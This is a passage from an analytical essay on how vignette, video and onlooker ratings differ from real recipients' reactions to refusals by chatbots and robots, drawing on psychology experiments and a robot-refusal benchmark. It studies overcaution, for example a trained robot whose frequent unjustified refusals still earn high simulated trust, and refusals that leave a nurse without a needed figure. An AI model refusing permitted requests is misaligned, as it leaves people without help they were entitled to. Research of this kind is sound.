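| Video matched what I would have done, out of 5 | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| Opened the door in person | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

Participants rated the robot that asked as more socially intelligent both online, by 0.68 points, and in person, by 0.52. The video results matched the in-person results in direction and roughly in size, but with only 13 people in each in-person group, the true effects could still differ quite a lot.

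The video was less useful for predicting what people would do. Hauser and colleagues asked viewers whether the video matched how they would likely behave, and treated the answers as a measure of willingness to help. For the silent robot, the average answer was 3.37, above the middle of the scale, yet only one person in 13 opened the door in person. The in-person participants were younger (21 on average, compared with 39 online), and an average score doesn't predict what share of people will help. Still, anyone relying on the online answers would probably have expected more people to open the door.

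Hauser and colleagues expect video to be less informative about longer interactions. It may also work less well for a robot's refusals. In their study, the robot made the request and passers-by could turn it down. The passers-by weren't waiting for anything from the robot, so viewers of the video didn't have to imagine going without something they needed.

### A refusal rule built from readers' ratings

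*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) already uses readers' judgments to build a refusal rule for a simulated robot. In its benchmark, Empathic Ethical Disobedience, the robot receives orders of uncertain risk and can comply, ask for clarification, propose something else, or refuse. A refusal can be plain, give a reason, express concern, or offer a safer alternative. The robot learns by trial and error to score well on a mixture of safety, task progress and the simulated user's trust.

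Some of the numbers behind that trust come from a vignette study, in which 54 people, mostly in Ukraine and with an average age of 22, read ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants saw one of three responses, chosen at random: the robot complied, refused with concern, or refused and offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Average trust was 2.84 out of 7 for compliance, 6.11 for the concerned refusal and 6.20 for the refusal with an alternative.

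**The target for trust.** Kuzmenko and Shvai rescaled each trust rating T to between 0 and 1 with the formula (T − 1)/6. The ratings averaged about 0.70, which they took as a balanced level of trust. In training, the robot loses reward if the simulated user's trust is more than 0.10 above or below that level.

But this average of 0.70 depends on which responses the researchers included, so it doesn't measure how much anyone should trust a robot. Roughly a third of the ratings were of unsafe compliance. If participants had rated only compliance, the same formula would have given about 0.31, and if they had rated only refusals, about 0.86.

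**How trust changes.** After each action, the simulation updates the user's trust:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + η₁ × (safe outcome) − η₂ × (violation) + η₃ × (explained refusal)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. λ sets how quickly trust fades, and the η values set how much each event matters. Kuzmenko and Shvai say they estimated the η values from the vignette ratings.

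In this equation, an explained refusal raises trust whether or not it was necessary. The vignettes couldn't show how much a mistaken refusal lowers trust, because every request in them was clearly risky. Participants never rated a plain refusal either, although the simulation includes a value for how much one upsets the user. The robot's reward includes a small penalty for refusing and a bonus for refusing a risky order, but neither measures how a person feels when the robot refuses a harmless one.

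**The refusal rule.** Kuzmenko and Shvai also fitted logistic curves, which turn a risk score into a probability:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b × risk + c)))

Here a and b are the same for every refusal style, and c differs between styles. A hand-written policy called Vignette-Gate uses the fitted model to decide whether an order is risky enough to refuse and which style to use. The table compares it with two simpler rules and a robot trained by reinforcement learning, across 100 simulated episodes.

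| | Risky orders that led to a violation | Refusals per episode | Justified refusals | Simulated trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2% | 0 | – | 0.16 |
| Refuse above a fixed risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.26 |
| Vignette-Gate | 24.9% | 10.8 | 87% | 0.52 |
| Trained robot | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.98 |

Vignette-Gate was hardly safer than the fixed threshold, but it earned twice as much trust from the simulated user. That user's reactions are based on the same ratings as Vignette-Gate, so the result isn't independent evidence that real users would trust it more.

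It's less clear how much the ratings shaped the trained robot. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in one place that they used the vignette-based models only for hand-written rules and evaluation, and in another that the fitted trust updates stayed in place throughout training. In either case, the training reward included the target for trust.

The trained robot prevented nearly all the violations, but about 22% of its refusals were unjustified, or roughly four per episode. Its simulated users still trusted it almost completely. Real users might not if a robot kept refusing harmless orders they needed it to carry out. To find out, researchers would have to add mistaken refusals to the vignettes, then test some of them on people who need a robot's help with a real task, such as moving a crate.

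## Do answers about imagined situations predict real reactions?

Answers about imagined situations often predict which option most people will choose, but they are much worse at predicting how many people will choose it or how strongly they will feel. In some experiments they got the most popular option wrong. This matters for refusals because many of the available ratings come from people who read about a request or pretended to make it. None of the experiments below involved an AI, but most kept people in the same role and changed only whether the event was real, so they come closer to measuring the exposure gap than the chatbot studies do.

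### Shocking one mouse to spare five

In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Psychologists have studied people's answers to such dilemmas for decades, nearly always with imaginary victims. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used live mice. The experiment brought 192 students at Ghent University, one at a time, into a room with two cages connected to a shock machine. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the machine would give a very painful but non-lethal shock to a cage of five mice, unless they pressed a button to send it to a cage with one mouse. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students in the room learned this only afterwards.

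In the room, 84% of students pressed the button, while 66% of those who imagined the situation said they would. The paper emphasises that people were twice as likely to stay passive when the mice were imaginary (34% against 16%). Most students in both groups favoured pressing, so a researcher using only the written version would have correctly identified the more popular option but overestimated how many people would decline to press.

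The students may not have believed in the shocks. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would come, but they were asked during a debriefing that also revealed the deception, so hindsight may have raised that figure. Someone who half suspects a bluff has less reason to hesitate over the button, which could explain some of the difference. However, Bostyn and colleagues found that suspicion didn't affect their results. The students also rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7, which suggests that most of them took the choice seriously.

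### Do people do what they said they would?

The mouse study also tested whether a person's answers to imaginary dilemmas predict what that person will do. All the students had rated ten standard dilemmas, and the researchers checked whether those who approved more of sacrificing one person to save several were also more likely to press the button. They were when the mice were imaginary (the odds ratio was 2.14, where 1 means no link), but when the mice were real the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior".

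Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other don't show that the two links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = 0.32). But the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the links may still differ.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned whether the dilemmas had failed to predict choices about real mice. The students had rated both the sacrifice and doing nothing, and the difference between the two ratings gave weak evidence that the dilemmas did predict real choices (p = 0.077). They also argued that trolley problems are most useful for comparing people's reactions to different cases, and shouldn't be expected to work as personality tests.

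In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that their study couldn't settle whether responses to imaginary dilemmas predict real choices less well than they predict imagined choices. They rejected the subtraction because it gives both ratings equal weight and discards information. They also argued that any link with real behaviour was too small to be much use.

The two groups also differed in timing. The students with imaginary mice answered straight after the ten dilemmas, when they could easily keep their answers consistent, while the others entered the laboratory one or two weeks later. That delay could have weakened the link between the students' dilemma answers and their later decisions, even if it made no difference that the mice were real.

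Later experiments found that answers about imaginary situations predict real choices to some extent. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or redirect it to a third person, and this time the shocks were real. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants had answered a set of imaginary dilemmas two weeks before. To redirect the shock, they had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that the earlier answers "moderately predict" what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection very modest in his article.

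Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third of them changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more fairly. A vignette about a single choice would have missed this, because they switched in response to what had happened the first time. Similarly, if a user has already been refused several times that week, a transcript of one refusal would miss how the earlier ones affect the user's reaction.

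Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a link over a much longer period. The 301 participants, who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier, decided which of other participants' $1 bonuses a trolley would destroy. People who had consistently chosen the fewest deaths in the imaginary problems were more likely to choose the fewest lost bonuses in the real ones. Some other links Dickinson tested were borderline. Participants also had little reason to abandon their principles with only a dollar at stake for each person.

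Evans and Brandt also cite a review of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of altruism reliably predicted behaviour when self-interest conflicted with the common good. So people's imagined answers give some information about what they will do. But a reward model learns from many people's pooled judgments, so its developer rarely needs to predict what one person will do. The change in the group's average, from 66% to 84%, is more relevant to the developer than how well the answers predict individual behaviour.

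### The gap can go either way

Real events don't always make people more willing to act, so researchers can't correct for the difference by assuming they do. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people were less willing to act when the events were real. Participants could click a switch to stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead.

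| | Said they would act (imagined) | Acted (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, students in Ghent | 66% | 84% |
| Children's meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

British participants were more willing to act than Chinese participants in both versions of the meals experiment, but the gap grew from 18 points to 31. Among the Chinese participants, a large majority in favour of acting became an almost even split.

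Bostyn and Roets replied that the two experiments involved very different harms. The meals were a gift that the children wouldn't have received without the experiment, and the loss would happen weeks later on another continent, while the mice were in the same room. These differences may explain why the results diverged, but nobody had used them to predict which way the results would differ. It would be just as hard to predict whether the nurse would mind a real refusal more or less than an imagined one.

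### Judging somebody else's decision

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas by arguing that few of us will ever have to decide whom to sacrifice, but we constantly judge other people's decisions, and answers to imaginary cases can show how we judge them. Someone reading about a refusal is also judging a decision they don't have to make. On this view, vignettes could be a good way to study readers even if they poorly predict what recipients will do.

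However, people may also judge a decision differently when it is real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, first asked 1,215 people to read one of several scenarios. In some, a man called Peter at a game show could save five contestants from losing their winnings by pressing a button that would make another contestant lose theirs instead. More readers thought Peter should press the button when he was an audience member than when he was a contestant.

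The researchers then ran a real quiz with 202 people and £10 prizes. Observers were more likely to say that a player should press the button (67%) than that an audience member should (47%), the reverse of the earlier result.

The evidence for this reversal is thin. In the imaginary version with £10 prizes, the difference between the two roles could be due to chance (p = 0.066). In the real quiz, the difference was barely significant when the researchers left out observers who had chosen the middle of the scale (p = 0.046), and not significant when they compared everyone's average ratings (p = 0.075). When they asked how right or wrong it would be to press the button, the actor's role made no detectable difference. The experiment shows that a vignette might give the wrong order even for onlookers, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

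The quiz also didn't ask the people with the most to lose, the players whose winnings were at stake, what they thought should happen. They saw a message telling them to wait. Third parties affected by a chatbot conversation are in a similar position, and their judgment is usually missing too.

### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found a much larger gap when helping someone cost money. They gave 20 participants £20 each and 20 chances to spend up to £1 to protect another person from an electric shock. A small payment made the shock milder, and £1 prevented it. Participants could keep whatever they didn't spend, and a random draw at the end could multiply it by up to ten. Before the task, participants had felt a mild shock themselves and met the other person, who was secretly working with the researchers. They then watched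 recordings of that person's hand being shocked, which they believed were live.

These participants kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep £1.53 on average. When the researchers described both versions to 88 other people, 74% wrongly predicted that participants would keep less money when the choice was real.

The format of the question probably exaggerated the gap. The readers had to choose between spending the £20 to prevent all the shocks and keeping the money, while the people in the laboratory could compromise in every round. A reader who would have paid 50p each round to make the shocks milder could not say so. The published average and spread for the readers are what we would get if two of them had kept everything and the other 24 had kept nothing.

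FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three more detailed imaginary versions:

- **A longer description.** 63 people read an account that gave more information about the situation.
- **The task on a computer.** 18 people went through all 20 rounds, imagining the money and the shocks.
- **The full staging.** 15 people also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that no money or further shocks were involved.

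The amount people kept rose with each step. With the full staging, people kept about as much as those who had real money and believed the shocks were real (p = 0.91 for the difference). These groups were small, so a true difference of a few pounds could have gone unnoticed. Still, people evidently don't need real consequences to make realistic choices if they have enough detail and can choose among the same options. The experiment can't separate the effects of detail and options, because the computer version both added detail and replaced one large decision with 20 small ones.

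Researchers could stage refusals in the same way. Zheng and colleagues gave their role-players a motive for each question, but no task that depended on the answer. A participant could play a nurse with a simulated patient, a time limit and a form she can't complete without the figure she asks the chatbot for. When the chatbot refused, she would have to look for the figure elsewhere or leave the form unfinished. She would know the patient wasn't real, but she would experience the inconvenience of being refused instead of guessing at it.

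### Expecting to object

People also mispredict how they will react when someone else behaves badly. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions. Most said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then staged such interviews with women who thought they were applying for a real job, and all of the women answered every question. The women who imagined the interview tended to expect anger, but fear was more common among those who went through it.

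Kawakami and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern with racism. People who imagined hearing a white person use a racist slur about a Black person expected to be very upset and to avoid the speaker. Those who heard the slur in a staged encounter reported little distress, and many chose the speaker as their partner for the next task.

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) asked some students to write a statement encouraging others to join a clearly unethical experiment. Of the students who only read about this request, fewer than 4% predicted that they would comply, about a third that they would refuse, and nearly two-thirds that they would report the experimenter. The order was reversed among those who received the request in person: 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter.

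These results suggest that role-players may overestimate how fiercely they would protest against a chatbot's refusal. But much of the gap between imagined and real reactions in these studies probably comes from social pressure. Confronting an interviewer or an experimenter is awkward, and an applicant who does it may not get the job. A chatbot user can press thumbs down without embarrassing anyone, so he may react more as he imagined. A real user also needs the answer, unlike a role-player, which could make his reaction stronger than the one he imagined.

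### When descriptions match real decisions

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) provide the best-known evidence that answers to descriptions can match real decisions. Some Swiss municipalities used to send residents leaflets describing each applicant for citizenship, then let them vote on each application by secret ballot. The researchers compared how characteristics such as country of origin affected these votes and survey answers about invented applicants.

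The effects in the survey were close to those in the real votes. The researchers tried several formats, and the most accurate was a paired conjoint design, which shows two applicants side by side in a table and varies their characteristics at random. Comparing two applicants probably makes people pay attention to the differences between them. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a later survey of Swiss attitudes to foreign aid, argues that conjoint designs also reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers, because people can trade one characteristic off against another without saying so openly.

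The Swiss result is more encouraging for studies of readers than for studies of recipients. The real voters were also readers, who judged strangers from a written description and didn't have to live with the decision as a rejected applicant did. The survey closely reproduced what they saw and what they had to decide. A similar survey about refusals might predict how a panel of readers would judge real transcripts. But the Swiss votes didn't measure how the applicants felt, so they aren't evidence that such a survey would predict how the nurse feels.

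The low personal stakes may also have helped. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that, in theory, people's stated intentions should match their behaviour more closely when they face little personal risk. If so, vignettes should predict reactions better for a refused question about cracking your knuckles than for one about a patient's overdose.

The Swiss survey used only text and the fully staged version of the shock experiment used a laboratory and an actor, but both came close to reality, and both gave people nearly the same information and options as the real event did. A study can imitate the situation of someone reading transcripts with text alone, but to imitate a recipient's situation, it would have to put people in need of an answer and then not give it to them.

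### Order and strength

People's answers to a vignette can show the order of their preferences correctly but not their strength. The mouse study is one example. The experiments on sycophancy and on robots showed signs of the same problem, since the imagined or filmed version and the live one produced effects in the same direction but not always of the same size. Whether this causes trouble in training depends on what else the developer considers.

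Suppose people rate three responses to the nurse's request out of 7. Some imagine making the request and others really make it. The developer subtracts a penalty from each rating for the risk that the response will harm someone else who sends the same words. All the numbers are invented.

| | Imagined rating | Real rating | Risk penalty | Imagined rating minus penalty | Real rating minus penalty |
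|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Partial compliance | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 | **3.5** |
| Explained refusal | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | **4.5** | 2 |

Both groups ranked the responses in the same order. If the developer used only the ratings, it would choose the full answer despite the vignette's error. If it had already decided to withhold the figure and was choosing only between partial compliance and an explained refusal, it would still choose partial compliance with either group's ratings.

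After the developer subtracts the penalty, an explained refusal scores best on the imagined ratings because the role-players hardly mind it. But people who need the answer mind a refusal much more, so partial compliance scores best on the real ratings. If the role-players had instead overestimated their annoyance, as people did when they imagined hearing a racist remark, the chatbot could end up disclosing more than it needed to.

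Only the differences between ratings matter, as with a reward model's scores, so it would do no harm if role-players rated everything a point too high. But they rated the explained refusal only 1.5 points below the full answer, while the real users rated it 4 points below.

The same thing can happen when the data are choices instead of ratings. Suppose a developer fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the choices in the mouse study. Pressing the button would score higher than doing nothing by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, using the imagined choices, and by ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66, using the real ones. On these scores alone, a model trained on either set would learn to press. But if the developer also subtracted 1 point for actively causing harm, the model trained on imagined choices would learn to do nothing, while the one trained on real choices would still learn to press.

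So vignettes are safer for choosing between two wordings of the same refusal than for deciding whether to refuse at all. Two wordings that withhold the same information pose much the same risk to other people, so the developer only needs to know which one users prefer. Deciding whether to refuse means weighing how much the nurse loses by being refused against how much an answer could harm someone else, and a preference ranking doesn't measure either. Wording is still worth testing with real users, because people's preferences can change with experience. The woman who came to see soft refusals as "camouflage" might well have preferred them in a vignette.

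## Why might an onlooker and the person refused disagree?

A refusal can make the person who asked feel accused, and it leaves her without what she wanted, while an onlooker loses nothing. She also knows why she asked, which the onlooker has to guess. Psychologists have tested several such explanations, mostly by having people judge other people, and some of the best-known results are fragile. Some of the explanations don't imply that anyone is biased, so we can't tell from a disagreement whose rating to trust.

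### Feeling judged

People often admire someone who refuses to do wrong, but those who have just done the same wrong may resent the person who refused. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four experiments on this.

In the first study, some participants made a speech against their own beliefs, then rated another person who had either made the speech too or refused on principle. They preferred people who had made it, whereas uninvolved observers preferred those who had refused.

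The second experiment used a task with racist undertones. Participants played detective and chose the most likely burglar from three suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only Black one. They also rated someone who had either accused that suspect (the obedient person) or refused to choose because the task was "obviously biased" (the rebel). According to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a detailed review of the paper, people who had already accused the Black suspect gave average ratings of 0.50 to the obedient person and −0.67 to the rebel. Observers, who hadn't yet done the task, gave the obedient person 0.12 and the rebel 0.98.

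The third experiment repeated the detective task with 117 men and asked how they thought the other person would see them. Those who had done the task expected the rebel to dislike them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their own dislike of the rebel. The expectation may not have caused the dislike, though, since people may also assume that anyone they dislike dislikes them too.

In the fourth study, everyone did the task, but some participants first had a chance to feel good about themselves by writing about a recent occasion when they had shown a quality that mattered to them. The others listed what they had eaten in the past two days (Reinhart, 2017, *Resenting moral rebels*). The people who wrote about themselves didn't reject the rebel. Monin and colleagues concluded that people resent rebels for threatening their positive view of themselves.

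This last result is doubtful. When other researchers repeated the fourth experiment online with 75 people, they found no statistically significant differences between the groups, although people still rated the rebel lower than the obedient person (0.27 against 0.98, p = 0.097). Monin objected that the new version had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a second failed attempt. Replication Index also argues that too many of the original p-values fall just below 0.05 to be a coincidence.

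However, the online replication didn't test the gap between participants and observers, because everyone in it did the task before rating anyone. Participants' and observers' preferences differed significantly in each of the first three original experiments, but the samples were small (60, 49 and 117 people). The results are therefore moderate evidence that taking part changes how people judge a refusal, and much weaker evidence that a short essay can undo the effect.

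A follow-up, *When principled deviance becomes moral threat*, tested two other explanations. Participants might have criticised the rebel to look better to others, or they might have stuck to a first impression that the task was harmless. Neither explained the result. A second study separated the rebel's moral stance from the act of rebelling, and both seemed to contribute to the dislike.

People can also feel judged when no one has criticized them. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin asked 47 meat-eating students to rate the morality of vegetarians and non-vegetarians, and to guess how vegetarians would rate the two groups. The students' own ratings of the two groups differed by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but they expected vegetarians' ratings to differ by 2.89. Students who expected a larger difference associated more negative words with vegetarians. In a second study of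 255 students, those who first thought about how vegetarians judged them rated vegetarians slightly more negatively.

In *Holier than me*, Monin (2007) reports that vegetarians rated meat-eaters' morality higher than the meat-eaters had predicted, so the meat-eaters were probably expecting more criticism than they would have received. He also argues that a reproach can sting even when its target doesn't think the matter is a moral one.

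If these findings extend to chatbots, users should mind a refusal more when it cites ethics. Leaving out the moral reason should help, but not completely, since refusal itself seems to cause some resentment. A user may also feel accused even if the chatbot doesn't accuse her of anything. The nurse, for example, might take "I can't help with that" to mean that the chatbot thinks she is planning a murder. Monin also found that the difference between participants and observers was greatest among people who considered morality central to who they were. If the same applies here, an angry rating is no sign that the user had bad intentions, since a conscientious nurse may be the most offended.

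The analogy has serious limits. The rebel refused the experimenter, not the participant, and the participant lost nothing by it. The participants had also already done something they might be ashamed of, while the nurse has only asked a question she considers proper. A closer match would be a student who has had one chatbot write him a fake doctor's note and then sees another chatbot refuse to write one. The nurse might mind being refused more than the participants minded the rebel, because the refusal is aimed at her and leaves her without the figure. But she might mind it less because her conscience is clear, or because she doesn't care what a chatbot thinks of her.

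The experiments may apply more directly to some readers, such as hired raters who regularly ask chatbots for the same kind of thing. These raters resemble the participants who had done the task, so they may resent an ethical refusal even though the request wasn't theirs. A developer could check for this by asking raters whether they have ever made similar requests.

The expectation that a chatbot will comply could lower both groups' ratings of a refusal without creating a gap between them. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that people who object on moral grounds seem less warm if they have little power, because others expect them to comply. Most people, including onlookers, expect a chatbot to comply as well.

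### Losing face

The politeness theory of linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson fits chatbots better because it deals with refusals aimed at the person who asked. In this theory, everyone has a public self-image, or face, with two parts. Positive face is the wish that others approve of us and of what we want. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without others imposing on us.

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory to robots that reject orders. Rejecting an order on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave it, because it expresses disapproval of what they wanted, and may threaten their negative face by getting in their way. A chatbot that can't do a task also gets in the user's way, but it doesn't express disapproval. So the theory predicts that recipients will prefer technical refusals to ethical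 ones, and that onlookers, whose face isn't at stake, will have less reason for that preference.

Chatbot Arena's users preferred technical refusals, unlike the LLM judges. This is weak evidence that onlookers and the people refused judge refusals differently, because the judges weren't human and the two kinds of refusal answered different prompts.

Briggs and colleagues distinguish a robot that says it would be bad to carry out the order from one that says the person is bad for giving it. A chatbot could likewise tell the nurse "I don't give out lethal doses" or "You shouldn't be asking for lethal doses". Both replies withhold the figure, but only the second blames her, so the theory also predicts that she will care more than a reader does about which one she gets. This would be easy to test by showing both wordings to recipients and readers.

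How much blame a person deserves depends partly on their intentions and reasons, and the machine often lacks this information. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position should soften its reply, look for more evidence, or ask a clarifying question. They also cite evidence that asking for clarification when an order is plainly wrong can have a bad influence on both the speaker and any bystanders. The nurse's request isn't plainly wrong, so a question would let her explain herself, although the chatbot still couldn't check her explanation.

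### Wanting what the refusal blocked

In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people lose a freedom they thought they had, they are motivated to get it back. He called this motive reactance. They may want the blocked option more than before, and may keep trying to get it.

Reactance overlaps with negative face, but it makes different predictions from moral reproach. The chatbot's reason shouldn't matter much, because a technical refusal blocks the nurse just as much as an ethical one. Her expectations should matter a great deal, because the refusal takes something away from her if she assumed that the chatbot would answer, but not if she knew that chatbots never give out lethal doses. Both the users and the professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation, and reactance is one reason to think this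 would help.

People who read about a refusal never expected an answer, so they have no freedom to regain. The same is largely true of role-players, since the experimenter gave them the request. If reactance, the urge to regain a lost freedom, is strong, ratings from both groups will understate how much a real user minds being refused.

The evidence that AI refusals cause reactance is indirect. Some users in Kireyev's chat logs apparently kept retrying a refused request, and some students at Tufts kept ordering the robot to knock down its tower. But people may try again simply because they still want the result. A proper test would warn half the participants that a chatbot might refuse to give them a piece of information, and measure how much all of them wanted it before and after the refusal. If refusals cause reactance, the unwarned participants should want the information more after the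 refusal, and the warned ones shouldn't.

### Underestimating how it feels

An onlooker may know that a refusal hurt and still underestimate how much. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments by Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald on this kind of empathy gap. The researchers used Cyberball, a computer game in which participants toss a virtual ball with two computer-controlled players they believe are people. Included participants received a third of the passes, and excluded participants received a tenth.

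Excluded players then rated other social rejections, such as not being invited to a party, as more unpleasant than included players did. They didn't rate events involving disappointment, anger or fear any differently. In a second experiment, the researchers told some included players that they had scored below average on a memory and intelligence test. Unlike being left out, this bad news didn't make them more sensitive to exclusion.

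The third experiment comes closest to comparing readers with recipients. One person played and was left out, while another watched and estimated how much it hurt. Observers underestimated the pain when they thought they were on a different team from the player, but their estimates didn't differ significantly from the player's own when they thought they were on the same team. This suggests that the nurse's colleague, who may identify with her, would judge her feelings better than a stranger reading the transcript. It also suggests that a developer could reduce the empathy gap by recruiting nurses to read nurses' conversations.

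A week after the game, excluded players also remembered their mood as better than they had reported at the time, while included players remembered theirs accurately. This is an exposure gap, since the players' role stayed the same and only the experience had faded. Such fading makes delayed ratings harder to interpret. If the nurse rates the refusal higher a week later, she may have decided that it was reasonable or forgotten how it felt.

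In the last experiment, middle-school teachers played the game and then read about a boy, Roger, who bullied a girl, Anna. Teachers who had been excluded in the game thought Anna was in more pain and wanted the school to support her more and punish Roger more severely. So a few minutes of being left out changed people's views on policy as well as their estimates of pain. Raters whom a chatbot had just refused might similarly favour a more permissive refusal policy, but that wouldn't make them better judges. Anna was invented, so nobody can say whether the excluded teachers were right about her pain or overestimated it.

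How far this applies to chatbots depends on whether a refusal feels like rejection. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed did feel rejected, including the man who thought of ChatGPT as a kind of friend. The nurse is more likely to feel annoyed or insulted, and exclusion in the ball game didn't change how people rated experiences of anger. The empathy gap is therefore probably larger for refusals in emotional conversations than for refusals to supply a fact.

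### Judging on someone else's behalf

People may also want a different response to a wrong done to them than to one done to someone else. In *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself* (FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, 2014), people who received an unfair offer of money preferred to compensate themselves and leave the other player alone, even when punishment was free. When they saw someone else receive the unfair offer, they switched to the most punitive option. Jay Van Bavel, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that third parties make decisions about justice that conflict with what victims want.

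Other studies have produced different results. *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019) used a similar game in which one player might keep 90 cents of a dollar and offer 10. The participant could then raise the victim's share to 90 cents and either leave the unfair player's money alone or reduce it. When full compensation was available, victims mostly chose it without punishing, and people deciding for others behaved similarly. *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* reports six experiments in which third parties tended to prefer compensating the victim.

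One experiment found the opposite of the 2014 result. Discover's *So Unfair! How the Brain Responds to Injustice* describes a game in which 53 men could spend their own chips to punish a player who had taken someone's chips. According to MDLinx's *This is your brain on injustice*, they spent more on punishment when they were the victims than when they were observers. Part of the difference between the two results may be that participants in this game had to give up chips to punish, whereas a reader who approves of a stern refusal gives up nothing. Still, these studies don't establish that onlookers are generally harsher than victims.

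Even if they were, the prediction for refusals would depend on whom the reader thinks has been wronged. If he suspects that the user wants to poison someone, he is acting for a possible victim and may welcome a stern refusal. If he believes that she is a nurse, he might think the chatbot has treated her unfairly and want to punish it with the lowest possible score, while she would rather just have the figure. He would then rate the refusal lower than she does.

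A reader might also approve of a stern refusal because they want to make a good impression. Heffner and FeldmanHall found that people preferred to deal with someone who had punished as a third party, but not with someone who had punished as a victim. This was partly because punishing made third parties, but not victims, look more moral. If raters want to make a good impression, they should favour stern refusals more when an employer or a colleague can see their ratings than when the ratings are anonymous.

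### Knowing why you asked

The nurse and the reader could disagree even if neither had any feelings about the refusal, simply because only she knows why she asked.

Suppose an answer is worth 1 point to an honest asker and does 40 points of harm if the asker is in despair. (These numbers are invented.) The nurse knows that she is honest, so for her the answer is worth 1. A reader who thinks that 5% of the people who send this message are in despair values the answer at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05, so he prefers a refusal. More generally, if an answer brings an honest asker a benefit B and does harm H when the asker is at risk, refusing is better whenever the share of askers at risk is greater than

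B / (B + H)

With these numbers the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%. A reader who thinks 1% of askers are at risk would side with the nurse. Readers can therefore disagree with her and with one another just because they guess differently about who sends such messages. A transcript can't show what share of askers are at risk, but a developer with data on many users might be able to narrow the estimate.

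Private knowledge doesn't always make the requester the better judge, though. Some requesters know of a harm and ignore it, as people did in the tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues. A reader with nothing to gain might give that harm more weight.

### What changes when the reader learns the purpose?

If a researcher told the reader why the user had asked, the gap would shrink under some of these explanations and hardly change under others. The table assumes that the reader initially approves of the refusal more than the user does.

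| Explanation | Reader learns that the purpose was harmless | Reader learns that the purpose was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The gap shrinks and may disappear | The gap grows, because he is now sure that refusing was right |
| Justice on others' behalf | The gap shrinks, and may reverse if he now thinks the chatbot wronged her | The gap grows |
| Moral reproach and loss of face | The gap shrinks a little, because he can see that the reproach was unfair but still isn't its target | The gap may grow, because he thinks she deserved the reproach |
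| Reactance | Little change | Little change |
| Empathy gap | Little change, unless he starts to identify with her | Little change, unless he identifies with her even less |

So if the reader's rating falls when he learns that she is a nurse, missing information may be only part of the explanation, because he may also have stopped wanting to see her told off. Researchers could test this by asking him to rate the decision to withhold the figure separately from the sternness of the wording. If only his rating of the decision changes, missing information is the likelier explanation.

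The researchers would also have to choose their question carefully. "Should this nurse have got the figure?" and "Should a chatbot refuse this message?" are different questions. Learning that she is a nurse should change a reader's answer to the first, but it has little bearing on the second, because the chatbot still couldn't have known. If the researchers asked only how good the response was, some readers would answer one question and some the other. The gap might then remain even though the readers knew everything the nurse did.

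This is also why a disagreement doesn't show who is biased. In the invented example, neither person is mistaken if the reader's 5% is accurate. The nurse is right that an answer would help her, and the reader is right that answering everyone would do more harm than good.

Even where feelings do affect the ratings, it can be hard to tell whose judgment they distort. In the experiments on moral rebels, one reason to trust the observers is that they had no self-image to protect. But nearly everyone who did the detective task accused the Black suspect, so most of the observers were probably admiring a refusal that they wouldn't have made themselves. They may not have realised how easy it was to go along with the task, which the participants knew from doing it.

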